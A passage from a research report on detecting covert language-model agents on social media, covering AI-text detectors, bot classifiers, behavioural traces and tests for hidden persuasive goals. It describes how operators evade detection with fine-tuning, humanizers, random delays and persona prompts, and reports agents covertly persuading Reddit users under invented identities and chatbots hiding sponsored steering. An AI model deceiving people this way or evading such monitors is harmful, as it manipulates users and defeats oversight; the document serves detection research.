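These tests used messages from the same two models as the training data. On tweets from the fox8 botnet, which used ChatGPT, the AUC for single messages was only about 0.72. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that even this figure may overstate how well the method would detect today's bots, since fox8 dates from 2023 and its bots had revealed themselves.

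Dawkins and colleagues tested what happens when an operator adapts the model. They took 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on 11 contested subjects, such as abortion and Brexit, and had four language models write tweets with the same topics and stances. They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, on 800 or 2,000 unrelated tweets. This cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. The table shows the accuracy for GPT-4o, where guessing would score 50 percent:

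| Detector | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Classifier trained on the same model's output | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

No off-the-shelf detector caught more than 5 percent of the fine-tuned models' tweets when false positives were limited to 1 percent. The detectors were from 2025, and commercial ones may have improved since.

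Dawkins and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested are not feasible unless the defender has the exact model that wrote the posts. Their results for GPT-4o are a little more encouraging. A classifier trained on the output of a sibling model, fine-tuned on fewer tweets from the same collection, was right about 69 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for one trained on the model's own output. A defender who fine-tuned similar models might therefore recover most of the available signal, although a real operator would not share the tweets it had used for fine-tuning. An accuracy of 70 percent is too low to judge a single post, but an account usually has more than one, and a defender could combine the results across them.

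### The best commercial results in 2026

Commercial detectors do much better on longer text that nobody has tried to disguise. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which used Pangram and GPTZero to check the sources that AI search engines cite, reports that they made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, including Reddit posts. But zero false positives in 200 texts is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5 percent. At that rate, if one post in 100 were machine-written, most of the posts flagged would be human-written.

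Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran the same two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When a model wrote new abstracts from the papers, Pangram missed about 3 percent and GPTZero about 15 percent. Each detector missed at least 96 percent of the model's abstracts after they went through a commercial "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to avoid detection.

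Many posts are also shorter than these detectors need. Pangram performs best on text with complete sentences and more than 100 words, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), which applied it to American campaign material. The paper's samples from X averaged 125 tokens, or roughly 95 words, compared with 662 tokens for campaign emails.

### Whether detection is possible in principle

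Better detectors might solve these problems, or better models might make them insoluble. Sadasivan and colleagues argue for the second possibility by asking how well the best conceivable detector could do. They use the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to any set of texts. It is 0 if people and the model write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so

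recall − false positive rate ≤ TV

If TV is 0.1, a detector with 1 percent false positives can catch at most 11 percent of machine text. Combining this limit over all thresholds gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The highest AUROC a detector can reach is 0.875 when the total variation distance between human and model text is 0.5, and 0.595 when the distance is 0.1. As models imitate people more closely, this distance should shrink and even the best detector's performance should get closer to chance.

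Although the inequality is a theorem, the claim that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is shrinking is an assumption. Sadasivan and colleagues support it with artificial text and with GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. Nobody can compute the distance for real language, so they first reduced the vocabulary to five groups of tokens. Larger models did come closer to human text. The fine-tuning results also support the assumption, and are probably better evidence because they concern actual tweets.

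Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but object that it applies to a single text. Their example is a Twitter account, from which an investigator can collect many posts. If the posts are independent, the number needed for a given AUC grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × ln(1 / (1 − AUC))

Halving the total variation distance between human and model writing quadruples the number of posts needed to tell them apart, but enough posts will always suffice unless people and the model write exactly alike. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that detection is still possible when the posts are related, though it requires more of them.

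The two results are compatible, because an agent that leaves one short comment may be undetectable from its text even if an agent that leaves hundreds can be detected. The undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView averaged about 50 comments each, so they would fall under the second case.

Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged one classifier's scores over 20 messages per account in the fox8 dataset, which raised its AUC from 0.72 to about 0.97. With independent messages and normally distributed scores, the AUC would have reached about 0.995, so the 20 messages carried about as much information as ten independent ones. Some of the improvement may also come from the choice of accounts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *TRACE-Bot* that the dataset's human accounts come from four older bot-detection collections. Averaging strengthens any consistent difference between the human and bot accounts,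 including differences in subject matter unrelated to who wrote the posts.

### Twenty posts from one account

Suppose a detector flags 40 percent of an agent's posts and 10 percent of a person's. If one account in 100 is an agent and everyone posts equally often, only 4 percent of flagged posts come from agents. An investigator could instead take 20 posts from each account and flag the account if the detector flags at least six. If the detector flags each post with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of reaching six is

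P(at least 6 of 20) = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts from 20. The rule catches 87 percent of agents and wrongly flags 1.1 percent of people. If one account in 100 is an agent, precision rises to 44 percent.

This gain depends on every person having the same 10 percent flag rate. Suppose instead that the detector flags 5 percent of posts by most people, but 55 percent of posts by the one person in ten whose style resembles a model's. The average flag rate is still 10 percent, but the rule now wrongly flags nearly everyone with that style, or about 10 percent of people. Taking 200 posts instead of 20 would not help, because it would measure each person's flag rate more precisely without revealing the reason for it.

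There is good evidence that detectors' errors depend on writing style. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The false positive rate ranged from 0 percent for Binoculars to 100 percent for a simple predictability test. After professional editors revised the manuscripts, the rate rose from 25 to 32 percent for Fast-DetectGPT and fell from 17 to 8 percent for MAGE. The authors and content were the same, so the changes came from the wording.

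On web pages, too, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that false positives clustered within sites, apparently because page templates triggered the detector. The false positive rates also exceeded the 1 percent target used to set the thresholds.

Both sides of the theoretical dispute compare a model's text with human text as if all human text came from one source, but an account belongs to one person with their own habits. Given enough posts, a detector could distinguish almost anyone from the average writer. Investigators would therefore have to set the threshold using whole accounts of known people, and count each person as one observation regardless of how many posts they wrote.

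### People who write with chatbots

Even a detector with no bias about style would flag people who use a chatbot to rewrite their posts. If it flagged 40 percent of their posts, as it does the agent's, the 20-post rule would flag 87 percent of these people. If one person in ten wrote this way, the overall false positive rate would rise from 1.1 to 9.8 percent, and precision would fall from 44 to 8 percent.

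Real detectors flag rewritten human text less often than text that a model composed, but the gap varies widely. The table combines the abstracts of Karr and colleagues with a test of open detectors by Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*:

| Detector | Text a model composed | Human text a model rewrote |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97% | 64–80% |
| GPTZero | 84–85% | 38–49% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 31% |
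| Binoculars | 94% | 15% |

The two commercial detectors flagged no human-written abstracts from before 2016 at the threshold used, and the open detectors had a false positive rate of 1 percent. Karr and colleagues asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which is more than correcting grammar, although they call the rewriting light.

The gap makes a stricter rule possible. If Pangram did as well on posts, and its errors were independent, requiring 18 flags out of 20 would catch 98 percent of agents that post a model's text unchanged. It would also flag between 1 and 21 percent of people who have a chatbot rewrite everything. But an operator could avoid the rule with a fine-tuned model or a humanizer, and an honest person has no reason to use either. Karr and colleagues found that honest editing led to more flags than deliberate evasion did.

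Some commercial detectors have a separate label for text that mixes human and AI writing. Not counting mixed text as AI protects people who edit with a chatbot, but it may also clear an agent whose operator revises its drafts. Counting it can raise the false positive rate. In a study of university applications, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both detectors rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT as "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" essays and accepted less confident verdicts.

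Ordinary use of this kind is now common. Karr and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged 9 percent of abstracts published from 2023 to 2025, and Pangram flagged 15 percent. Neither had flagged any of the older abstracts, so much of the increase probably reflects real use of language models. Pangram's rate ranged from 2 percent in chemistry to 27 percent in theology, though part of that difference may come from the style of each field.

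Social media companies encourage the practice. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), 17 of 40 platforms offer their own AI tools, and Meta's include writing assistants for posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite research that found a substantial rise in AI-generated text on social media since 2022. None of these figures measures the share of users who rewrite their posts with a chatbot, so the one in ten above is only an illustration. Dawkins and colleagues point out that such help is especially valuable to people writing in a second language, so the share may be higher among them.

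### What "machine-written" proves about an account

If a detector has been reliable on writing by similar people, a high flag rate over many of an account's posts is good evidence that a language model produced much of the wording. It does not show whether the account is automated. A person may have chosen the argument, asked a chatbot to phrase it and pasted in the result, or a program may have done all of this without anyone reading the post.

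The wording also does not reveal whom the account serves. Two unconnected accounts may write alike because they use the same popular chatbot. Even a genuine watermark would identify only the model, whose owner may have millions of customers.

A low flag rate is even weaker evidence, because an investigator would expect one from both a paid human troll and an agent built on a fine-tuned model. If half of all agents used models whose posts the detector flagged only as often as a person's, the 20-post rule would catch 44 percent of agents instead of 87 percent.

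Text scores are more useful for deciding which accounts to examine than which to remove. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their classifier for automatic bans and that a person should review any punishment. Machine-written text can also contradict an account's claim, such as that its owner writes every word unaided. In most other cases investigators need another kind of evidence as well, so Wang and colleagues treat AI-text scores as auxiliary features alongside an account's behaviour.

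## Whether an account's behaviour gives an agent away

An account's behaviour includes when it posts, how quickly it replies, what it writes about and how these habits change over months. Most of this depends on the program that runs the language model as well as on the model itself. The program sets when the agent starts, how long it delays a reply and how many replies it sends in a day, and the operator can change those settings without changing the model.

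### Five traces of automation

| Trace | Why simple bots showed it | Must a language-model agent show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular posting rhythm | A timer started the script at fixed intervals | No; the program can draw each waiting time at random |
| Very fast replies | The script answered as soon as it found a keyword | No; the program can wait as long as a person would need to read and type |
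| No daily gaps | A server runs all night | No; the operator can choose hours that suit the persona's time zone |
| Narrow range of topics | The script had one product or slogan to promote | No, but some posts still have to serve the goal |
| No change, or one abrupt change | The script stayed the same until the operator replaced it | Not on a new account; a bought or stolen one may change abruptly when the agent takes over |

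An operator can hide an agent's posting rhythm, speed and overnight activity with a few lines of code. But covering a wider range of topics requires extra posts that persuade nobody, and a consistent history takes months to build.

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, shows what these traces look like when agents have little reason to hide them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, studied posting rhythm there. Many Moltbook agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at set intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li measured how regular each account's posts were:

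coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one that posts at random moments scores about 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of an agent running by itself and those above 1 as signs of a person prompting it. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 percent scored above 1.

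*Form Without Function* (2026) interprets irregular timing on the same site differently. Of 100 highly active agents, 99 acted at irregular intervals, but the paper concludes that they were automated because their median gaps were under four minutes and often under one. Li counted only posts, whereas this study also counted comments, but irregular timing is still weak evidence that a person runs an account.

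A single outage can also distort the measure. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours a few days after it opened. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from one 44-hour gap, would score 1.02 and fall in Li's irregular group unless the calculation excluded the outage.

Speed and volume were more revealing. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent that wrote 6,224 comments in 11 days, an average of about one every two and a half minutes. Almost half of the gaps between its comments were under five seconds, and some comments of more than 500 characters appeared milliseconds apart, faster than any person could type them. But delays are easy to add, and researchers who want convincing agents already add them. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) presents a simulator that gives language-model agents human-like timing.

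High volume is harder to disguise, because an operator who wants thousands of comments from one account has to post them. But persuasion may not require that many. The undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView averaged only one comment every two or three days, so an investigator would have little timing data to analyse.

An account that posts at every hour of the day for weeks is probably automated or shared by several people, but a nightly gap in posting does not show whether a person or a program runs the account.

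### Older detectors on a simulated botnet

To test detectors on agents that hide such traces, *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,907 people's accounts from six Reddit news forums with 1,000 bots that GPT-4o-mini ran in a copy of those forums. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics, and to hide this by discussing many other news stories. The researchers matched the bots to real users on measures such as posting frequency, the ratio of posts to comments and the number of forums used.

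The table compares the accuracy of older detection methods on the resulting dataset, BotSim-24, with their accuracy on TwiBot-20. The researchers trained each method on one part of the dataset and tested it on another.

| What the method uses | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity numbers | 80–86% | 71–78% |
| Text | 71% | 51% |
| Text and profile numbers | 85% | 68% |
| Links between accounts | 77–87% | 73–90% |

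About 66 percent of the accounts in BotSim-24 are human, so a program that labelled every account human would be more accurate than the text method and nearly as accurate as the one that adds profile numbers. The activity numbers still helped a little, even though the team had tried to disguise them.

Qiao and colleagues conclude that links between accounts are the most promising signal, but they also explain why these links look more useful in their data than they are. They collected the human posts before the simulation began, so bots could reply to people but no person ever replied to a bot. A detector can therefore learn to recognise accounts that never receive a human reply, whereas an agent that holds real conversations would receive them. When the researchers reversed some of the links at random, to imitate people answering bots, the best methods became less accurate.

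### TRACE-Bot

TRACE-Bot, by Wang and colleagues, is one of the newest detectors built specifically for language-model bots. It classifies one account at a time:

1. The language model GPT-2 converts the text of the profile, such as the name and biography, into numbers.
2. The program writes the account's history as a string of letters, one each for an original post, a repost or a reply, and compresses the string like a computer file. A repetitive history shrinks more than a varied one.
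3. Two AI-text detectors score every post, and the program summarises the scores, for example by their average and spread.
4. A small neural network combines these results with profile numbers, such as the follower count, and classifies the account as a bot or a human.

The string of letters records the order of actions but not the time between them, so this part of TRACE-Bot cannot detect an unnatural rhythm or an impossibly fast reply.

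TRACE-Bot was right about 98.5 percent of accounts in the fox8 dataset and 97.5 percent in BotSim-24. Wang and colleagues also measured what each kind of data achieved alone:

| Data used | fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Order of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

Detection using only an account's profile worked as well as the whole system on fox8 and better on BotSim-24. Detection using only behaviour worked fairly well on fox8, a botnet whose operators made little effort to hide it, but was close to guessing on BotSim-24, whose bots were designed to act like people.

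This pattern suggests that TRACE-Bot may have learned how each dataset was made, as older classifiers did with the "earthquake" collection. The fox8 bots mainly promoted cryptocurrency, while the humans come from older collections. The paper's example of a correct detection is an account called "BTC Hope" with cryptocurrency hashtags in its biography. The detector also uses each account's declared time zone, which Twitter had stopped releasing by 2020. If the human profiles were saved before Twitter stopped releasing time zones, a filled-in time zone would be enough to identify an account as human.

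On BotSim-24, the older methods that used only numerical profile data reached at most 78 percent. TRACE-Bot also uses the names and descriptions in profiles, which GPT-4o-mini had invented for the bots, so it probably learned to recognise the style of that model's invented profiles. An operator could avoid this kind of detection by using another model or copying real profiles.

Wang and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test accounts. They did not train on fox8 and test on BotSim-24, or the reverse, so their scores do not show whether TRACE-Bot would detect a botnet that was not in its training data.

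### BotDMM

*BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to use change over time to classify an account as a human, a traditional bot or a language-model bot. It divides the account's history into periods and describes each one by the account's posts, who does what to whom in each sentence, and the account's links to other accounts. One part of the program follows the content from period to period, and another follows the links. The program then removes overlap between the two descriptions and classifies the account.

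It correctly classified 88.3 percent of accounts in the main test, compared with 85.6 percent for the next best method. On BotSim-24, which labels accounts only as human or bot, it scored 95.4 percent against 90.8 percent.

However, the researchers constructed the language-model bots in the main test rather than observing real ones. They took 3,000 old bots from TwiBot-20, replaced their posts and biographies with text from Chirper, a social platform populated by language-model characters, and relabelled them. The follower counts and other account data still belonged to the old bots. A detector could therefore find this class by learning to distinguish Chirper text from Twitter text.

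The histories are partly artificial too. Duan and colleagues assumed that the posts and links in the dataset were in chronological order, and they simulated how each account's links changed between periods. They also tested versions of BotDMM with some parts removed, and each scored less than two percentage points below the full model. None of these versions left out the division into periods, so the tests do not show whether following change over time helped.

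The BotSim-24 result is not a test on an unfamiliar source either. The change from three classes to two suggests that the team retrained BotDMM on that dataset. A method that uses links could also exploit the dataset's missing human replies.

### Bots that learned to avoid a detector

In March 2026, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues reported an experiment with bots that adjusted their behaviour while real people were watching (*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*). They analysed data from five days on DartPost, a research platform that resembles Twitter. The bots used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. They gained points for attracting human followers and moving opinion towards their side, and lost points when an automatic detector suspended them.

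Four campaigns, each with 20 bots, promoted views on subjects such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. Each began with five active bots and kept 15 in reserve to replace suspended ones. The bots could choose when to post, follow, like or stay inactive, and how positive to make a post. The paper does not say that a language model wrote the posts, so the experiment is evidence about adaptive behaviour rather than fluent conversation.

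The researchers recruited 225 people, of whom 86 took an active part. At the end of each day, participants reported accounts they thought were bots, without learning whether they had been right. The table compares their reports with several detectors:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports, weighted by each person's reliability | 64.5% | 67% | 51% |
| Detectors without training on this platform | 38.5–55.8% | 35–56% | 9–100% |
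| Detectors retrained on this platform, combined | 77.7% | 83% | 68% |
| People and retrained detectors combined | 79.5% | 87% | 68% |

A detector that called every account a bot had a precision of 51 percent, so about half of the accounts in this comparison must have been bots. Across the whole platform, the share was 26 percent. Guessing would therefore score about 50 percent in this comparison, and the detectors without local training did little or no better.

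Retraining helped even the kind of detector that the bots had learned to avoid. Its accuracy rose from 47 percent when trained on TwiBot-20 to 72 percent when trained on accounts from the experiment. But those accounts included bots from the same campaigns it then had to detect, so a platform would need to identify some of a campaign's bots before it could retrain a detector this way.

Adding people's reports raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, which is about three accounts if the comparison covered roughly 160. Each participant's reports were weighted by how well that participant had done on the same accounts, which inflates the result. Without weights, people's accuracy was 58 percent. The paper recommends another combination because of its reported F1 of 0.80, but that method's stated precision of 74 percent and recall of 75 percent give an F1 of 0.74.

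The best combination still wrongly flagged about one human in ten, judging by its precision and recall. If one account in 100 were a bot, only about 6 percent of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

Participants' reports were most useful when several people reported the same account. Of the accounts reported once, 47 percent were bots, compared with six of the seven accounts reported four times. But nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Participants did not improve over the five days, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which reports were correct.

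### How well people recognise a machine in conversation

Forum readers can judge an agent by how it converses as well as by its posting history. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants message a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. The 284 participants played 1,023 such games. The researchers delayed the machine's replies according to message length, so speed did not give it away.

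When GPT-4.5 was told to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, participants chose it as the human in 73 percent of games, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without those instructions, they chose it in 36 percent of games. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 percent. Much of GPT-4.5's success therefore came from the character description, which any operator can write.

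These participants knew that one of their two partners was a machine and could compare it directly with a person. Forum users usually have neither advantage, although they can look through an account's older posts. Several generations of more capable models have appeared since the test, so its results probably understate how convincing a current agent can be.

Participants trying to tell models from people often relied on misleading cues. The reason they gave most often was linguistic style, such as a typing mistake, which a model can imitate. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made participants more accurate. Software can detect differences that people miss. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), a trained classifier distinguished models' replies from human ones with at least 85 percent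 accuracy.

Building bots does not seem to make people more confident that they can spot them. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes Capture the Narrative, a four-week competition in which 108 teams from 18 Australian universities tried to sway a fictional election. Each team could run up to 40 bots on a simulated social network where the only voters were 4,000 language-model citizens. The teams' bots wrote about 7 million posts, roughly 60 percent of everything on the platform.

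The organisers surveyed 256 students beforehand and 83 afterwards. Confidence in detecting bots did not change, and the median stayed at the midpoint of the scale. Only 40 percent thought they could distinguish other teams' bots from the organisers' citizens. Software ran both kinds of account, so this question was about telling the teams' accounts from the organisers', not automated accounts from human ones. The survey measured confidence, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether the students got better at either task.

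Agents that can behave subtly do not necessarily do so. The competition's scoring rewarded engagement, and seven of the 44 students who described their strategy afterwards said they had turned to mass posting. Operators whose clients pay for visible activity may do the same, which would make their accounts easier to find than those of an operator who wants only a few good conversations.

### Questions put to a suspect account

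An investigator can question an account instead of waiting for it to reveal itself. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, participants who said something strange to see the reaction or tried to override the machine's instructions were the most accurate. Few people tried either approach. Most made small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective.

Failing such a test is much more informative than passing it. Suppose one account in 100 is an agent, and a question exposes 30 percent of agents but wrongly flags only one person in 1,000. An account that fails then has a 75 percent chance of being an agent, while one that passes still has a 0.7 percent chance, down from 1 percent. If one person in 100 answers like a machine as a joke, the chance after a failure drops to 23 percent.

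Each test depends on a weakness and can stop working when someone removes it. Questions about recent events might catch a model whose training data end earlier, but Jones and Bergen included recent news in the model's instructions. Tests that try to override a model's instructions can stop working even if no operator responds to them, because developers have their own security reasons to stop strangers from doing this. A model may know more than a person plausibly would, so participants also judged more accurately when they noticed that a partner didn't know something, but an operator can tell the model to admit ignorance.

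None of these studies measured how quickly a test becomes less effective. A question that an investigator keeps private will probably stay useful longer than one that spreads on social media, where operators can read it. Investigators could check whether a test still works by trying it regularly on current models and on people.

Tests can also misidentify who controls an account. Moltbook, which is meant to exclude humans, briefly suspended the agent that commented extremely fast because it had failed a challenge to prove it was an AI. On an ordinary platform, a person who uses a chatbot for help with English might fail a test designed to detect machines, while an agent could pass if its operator answered the difficult questions. The r/ChangeMyView researchers, for example, could have replied themselves during their manual review whenever someone became suspicious.

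## Detecting a hidden persuasive goal

An agent can write like a person and post at human hours, but it still has to push people towards something. Investigators could therefore look for signs of a persuasive goal instead of signs of automation. An account can hide the goal itself, the client who benefits from it, and the fact that it is trying to persuade anyone.

Suppose a gas company pays for an agent that joins a town's online forum to stop a wind farm. The agent might argue openly against the wind farm and hide only the company's involvement. Or it might pose as an undecided neighbour who passes on facts, which also hides the goal and the attempt at persuasion. The side its messages favour could reveal the goal, but not who is paying. Evidence of the company's involvement is more likely to be in payments or instructions, which other forum users never see.

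People can know who is behind a message and still underestimate the attempt to persuade them. In their chatbot experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Showing participants the chatbot's instructions still halved its effect. The instructions revealed the chatbot's stance, its method and the order to conceal its goal all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these reduced the effect.

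### Counting which way the messages push

One way to look for a hidden goal is a lean test, which has three steps:

1. Choose a question with two sides, such as whether to build the wind farm.
2. Record which side each of the account's messages helps, and leave out messages that help neither.
3. Compare the result with the split expected from a neutral account.

The number of messages needed depends on how far the account leans:

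n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the share of messages that a neutral account would write for one side, and p₁ is the suspect account's true share. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the significance level at 5 percent and the power at 80 percent. The test then wrongly flags one neutral account in 20 and catches four in five accounts that lean by the stated amount. If a neutral account would split its messages evenly, the numbers are:

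| True split of messages | Messages needed |
|---|---|
| 80/20 | 20 |
| 70/30 | 47 |
| 60/40 | 194 |
| 55/45 | About 780 |

The undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView wrote about 50 comments each, which would be enough to detect a 70/30 lean. But with 47 messages, the test would detect a 55/45 lean only about 9 percent of the time.

Real messages would provide less information than assumed in these figures. If the coder misjudged the direction of one message in ten, a 70/30 split would look like 66/34, and the number of messages needed would rise from 47 to about 75. It would rise further if an account repeated itself, because repeated versions of the same argument are not independent observations.

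The formula also requires a neutral expectation, which is easy to define in a shop. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* had 2,012 people choose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were designated as sponsored, so without steering, people should choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. They did so 61 percent of the time when the chatbot had instructions to promote those books, and 41 percent when it also had instructions to hide the promotion.

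An auditor who knew which books were sponsored could expect to detect even the concealed steering from the choices of about 34 customers. Only 15 percent of the customers who were covertly steered noticed any bias. Pooled data can therefore reveal a goal that most customers miss.

Politics has no baseline equivalent to a random fifth. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots given liberal or conservative instructions with a neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. An auditor who expected an even split might have called it biased. Using the other people in a discussion as the baseline would not solve this, because anyone who disagreed with the majority would then appear biased.

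### What to record in each message

Looking for manipulative techniques may not help. In the part of the same experiment where participants divided a city budget, Fisher and colleagues found that the biased and neutral chatbots did not differ significantly in their use of techniques such as appeals to values or authority. They differed in what they emphasised. The conservative chatbot, for example, talked more about security, and the liberal one talked more about fairness and equality or the economy.

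An auditor should also record what a message plays down. In the bookshop, the chatbot added caveats to its descriptions of unsponsored books and kept those descriptions short. Both predicted customers' choices better than praise for the sponsored books did. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of unsponsored books, but only 29 words longer when the chatbot was instructed to conceal its aim. These instructions weakened the evidence, but they also made the chatbot less persuasive.

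### Searching without knowing the goal

The auditor in the bookshop example knew which products to check. Someone investigating an unfamiliar account might have to test 100 possible causes, and at the 5 percent significance level a neutral account would appear biased on about five of them. If the investigator corrects for this by requiring a level of 0.05 percent for each cause, detecting a 70/30 lean takes about 113 messages on the same cause, up from 47.

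Language models that judge other models' answers also do better when they know what to look for. Srivastav and colleagues tested this on answers from two small models that they had set up to manipulate users in ten ways, including commercial and political manipulation. Half of the answers were manipulative. The table shows the errors of two judges:

| Judge | What it knew | Manipulative answers missed | Clean answers flagged |
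|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The type of manipulation | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | Only that there might be some | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | The type of manipulation | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | Only that there might be some | 27% | 10% |

If one answer in 20 were manipulative, about 32 percent of GPT-4.1's flags would be correct when it was told the type of manipulation to look for, and 18 percent when it was not. The main change with GPT-5.4, a more capable model, was fewer false alarms and more misses. The test was easier than real auditing because each manipulation was overt and fit in a single reply.

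Srivastav and colleagues could clearly define the correct answer because they controlled when the manipulation occurred. They point out that auditors of deployed systems have no such answer to check against, and that the line between helpful persuasion and covert manipulation often depends on context.

### A sincere partisan also leans

Even a perfect measurement of an account's lean would not show that the account is deceiving anyone. A retired engineer who hates wind farms may argue against them in every post, and the lean test would flag that account far more readily than a careful agent whose posts split 55/45 between the two sides.

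Suppose 1,000 accounts discuss the wind farm: 10 agents with a 70/30 lean, 300 sincere partisans who lean at least as strongly, and 690 people with no lean. With 47 messages from each account, the test would flag about 8 agents, at least 240 partisans and about 35 of the others. Fewer than 3 percent of the flagged accounts would be agents. Collecting more messages would not help much, because the test would also flag more of the partisans.

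To show deception, an investigator would need to find a conflict between how an account presents itself and what it does. An account that claims to be undecided but pushes one way in 90 percent of its messages is more suspicious than an open campaigner with the same record. An account that claims to be a nurse in one thread and a lawyer in another is also suspicious. Neither conflict proves that the account is run by a language model, because people also feign neutrality and invent credentials online. An operator can avoid both conflicts by having the agent declare its side and keep to one biography.

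The lean test can also miss agents that have no fixed side. The comments from the Reddit experiment covered 1,515 threads, on subjects from Costco's chicken to the alliance between America and Europe. The agents tried to change the view of whoever had started each thread, so their comments probably had no consistent political direction. The accounts that IntelEye ran before Israel's elections argued both for and against the prime minister, so pooling them could have hidden any lean.

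### Whether covert agents share a style of argument

If agents do not share a direction, they might still share a way of arguing. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model code 1,532 comments from the Reddit experiment for references to identity, appeals to authority, and agreement or disagreement with the other person. They compared the results with earlier studies of human comments on the same forum:

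| Feature | Agents' comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claims an identity or refers to one | 67% | No comparison |
| Appeals to an outside authority, such as a law or report | 75% | Less common than personal experience |
| Appeals to personal experience | 65% | The most common kind of authority, but in a minority of comments |
| Disagrees with or corrects the other person | 93% | About as common as agreement |
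| Agrees at least in part | 73% | About as common as disagreement |

The identity figure combines comments in which an agent claimed an identity or experience of its own (43 percent) with comments coded as referring to the other person's identity (46 percent). Some published examples of the second kind only mention teenagers or American tourists as part of the subject. People discussing the same subjects would probably mention them too, so the 46 percent is weak evidence of tailoring. The agents' claims about themselves are more telling, because software has no profession or childhood. But readers could not tell that those claims were false unless they already knew that software had written the comments.

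The difference between agents and humans in appeals to authority looks large, but the human figures come from different threads. Length could also explain part of it. The agents' comments had a median of 226 words, and a longer comment has more room for at least one appeal to authority. If the human comments were shorter, a smaller share would contain one even if people appealed to authority just as often per sentence. Jaidka and Ahmed call for a comparison within the same threads.

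This profile may not identify agents elsewhere. The Zurich researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had previously changed someone's view on the forum. For each thread, the system generated 16 replies, and a language model selected one through a tournament. The profile may therefore reflect what that model rated as persuasive, or what had worked for people on the forum. The published data do not record which model or instructions produced each comment, so nobody can check whether the profile holds across different models and instructions.

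Another operator could remove much of the profile by telling its agents to cite no sources and agree more often. The profile is best treated as a description of one experiment until someone tests it on comments from a different operation and on human comments from the same discussions.

Detectors of covert advertising have a similar problem. According to *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026), there is no public dataset of real advertisements written by language models. One dataset contains 11,303 answers from two commercial chatbots, and its creators had GPT-4 insert advertisements into 6,401 of them. A classifier trained on these answers could learn how GPT-4 inserts advertisements when researchers ask it to, which may differ from how a company would insert them.

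### How often people notice

If software cannot reliably identify a hidden goal, the people in the conversation might. In an early test, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) instructed a GPT-4 shopping assistant to steer people towards one of two products. About 36 percent of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them towards the other product.

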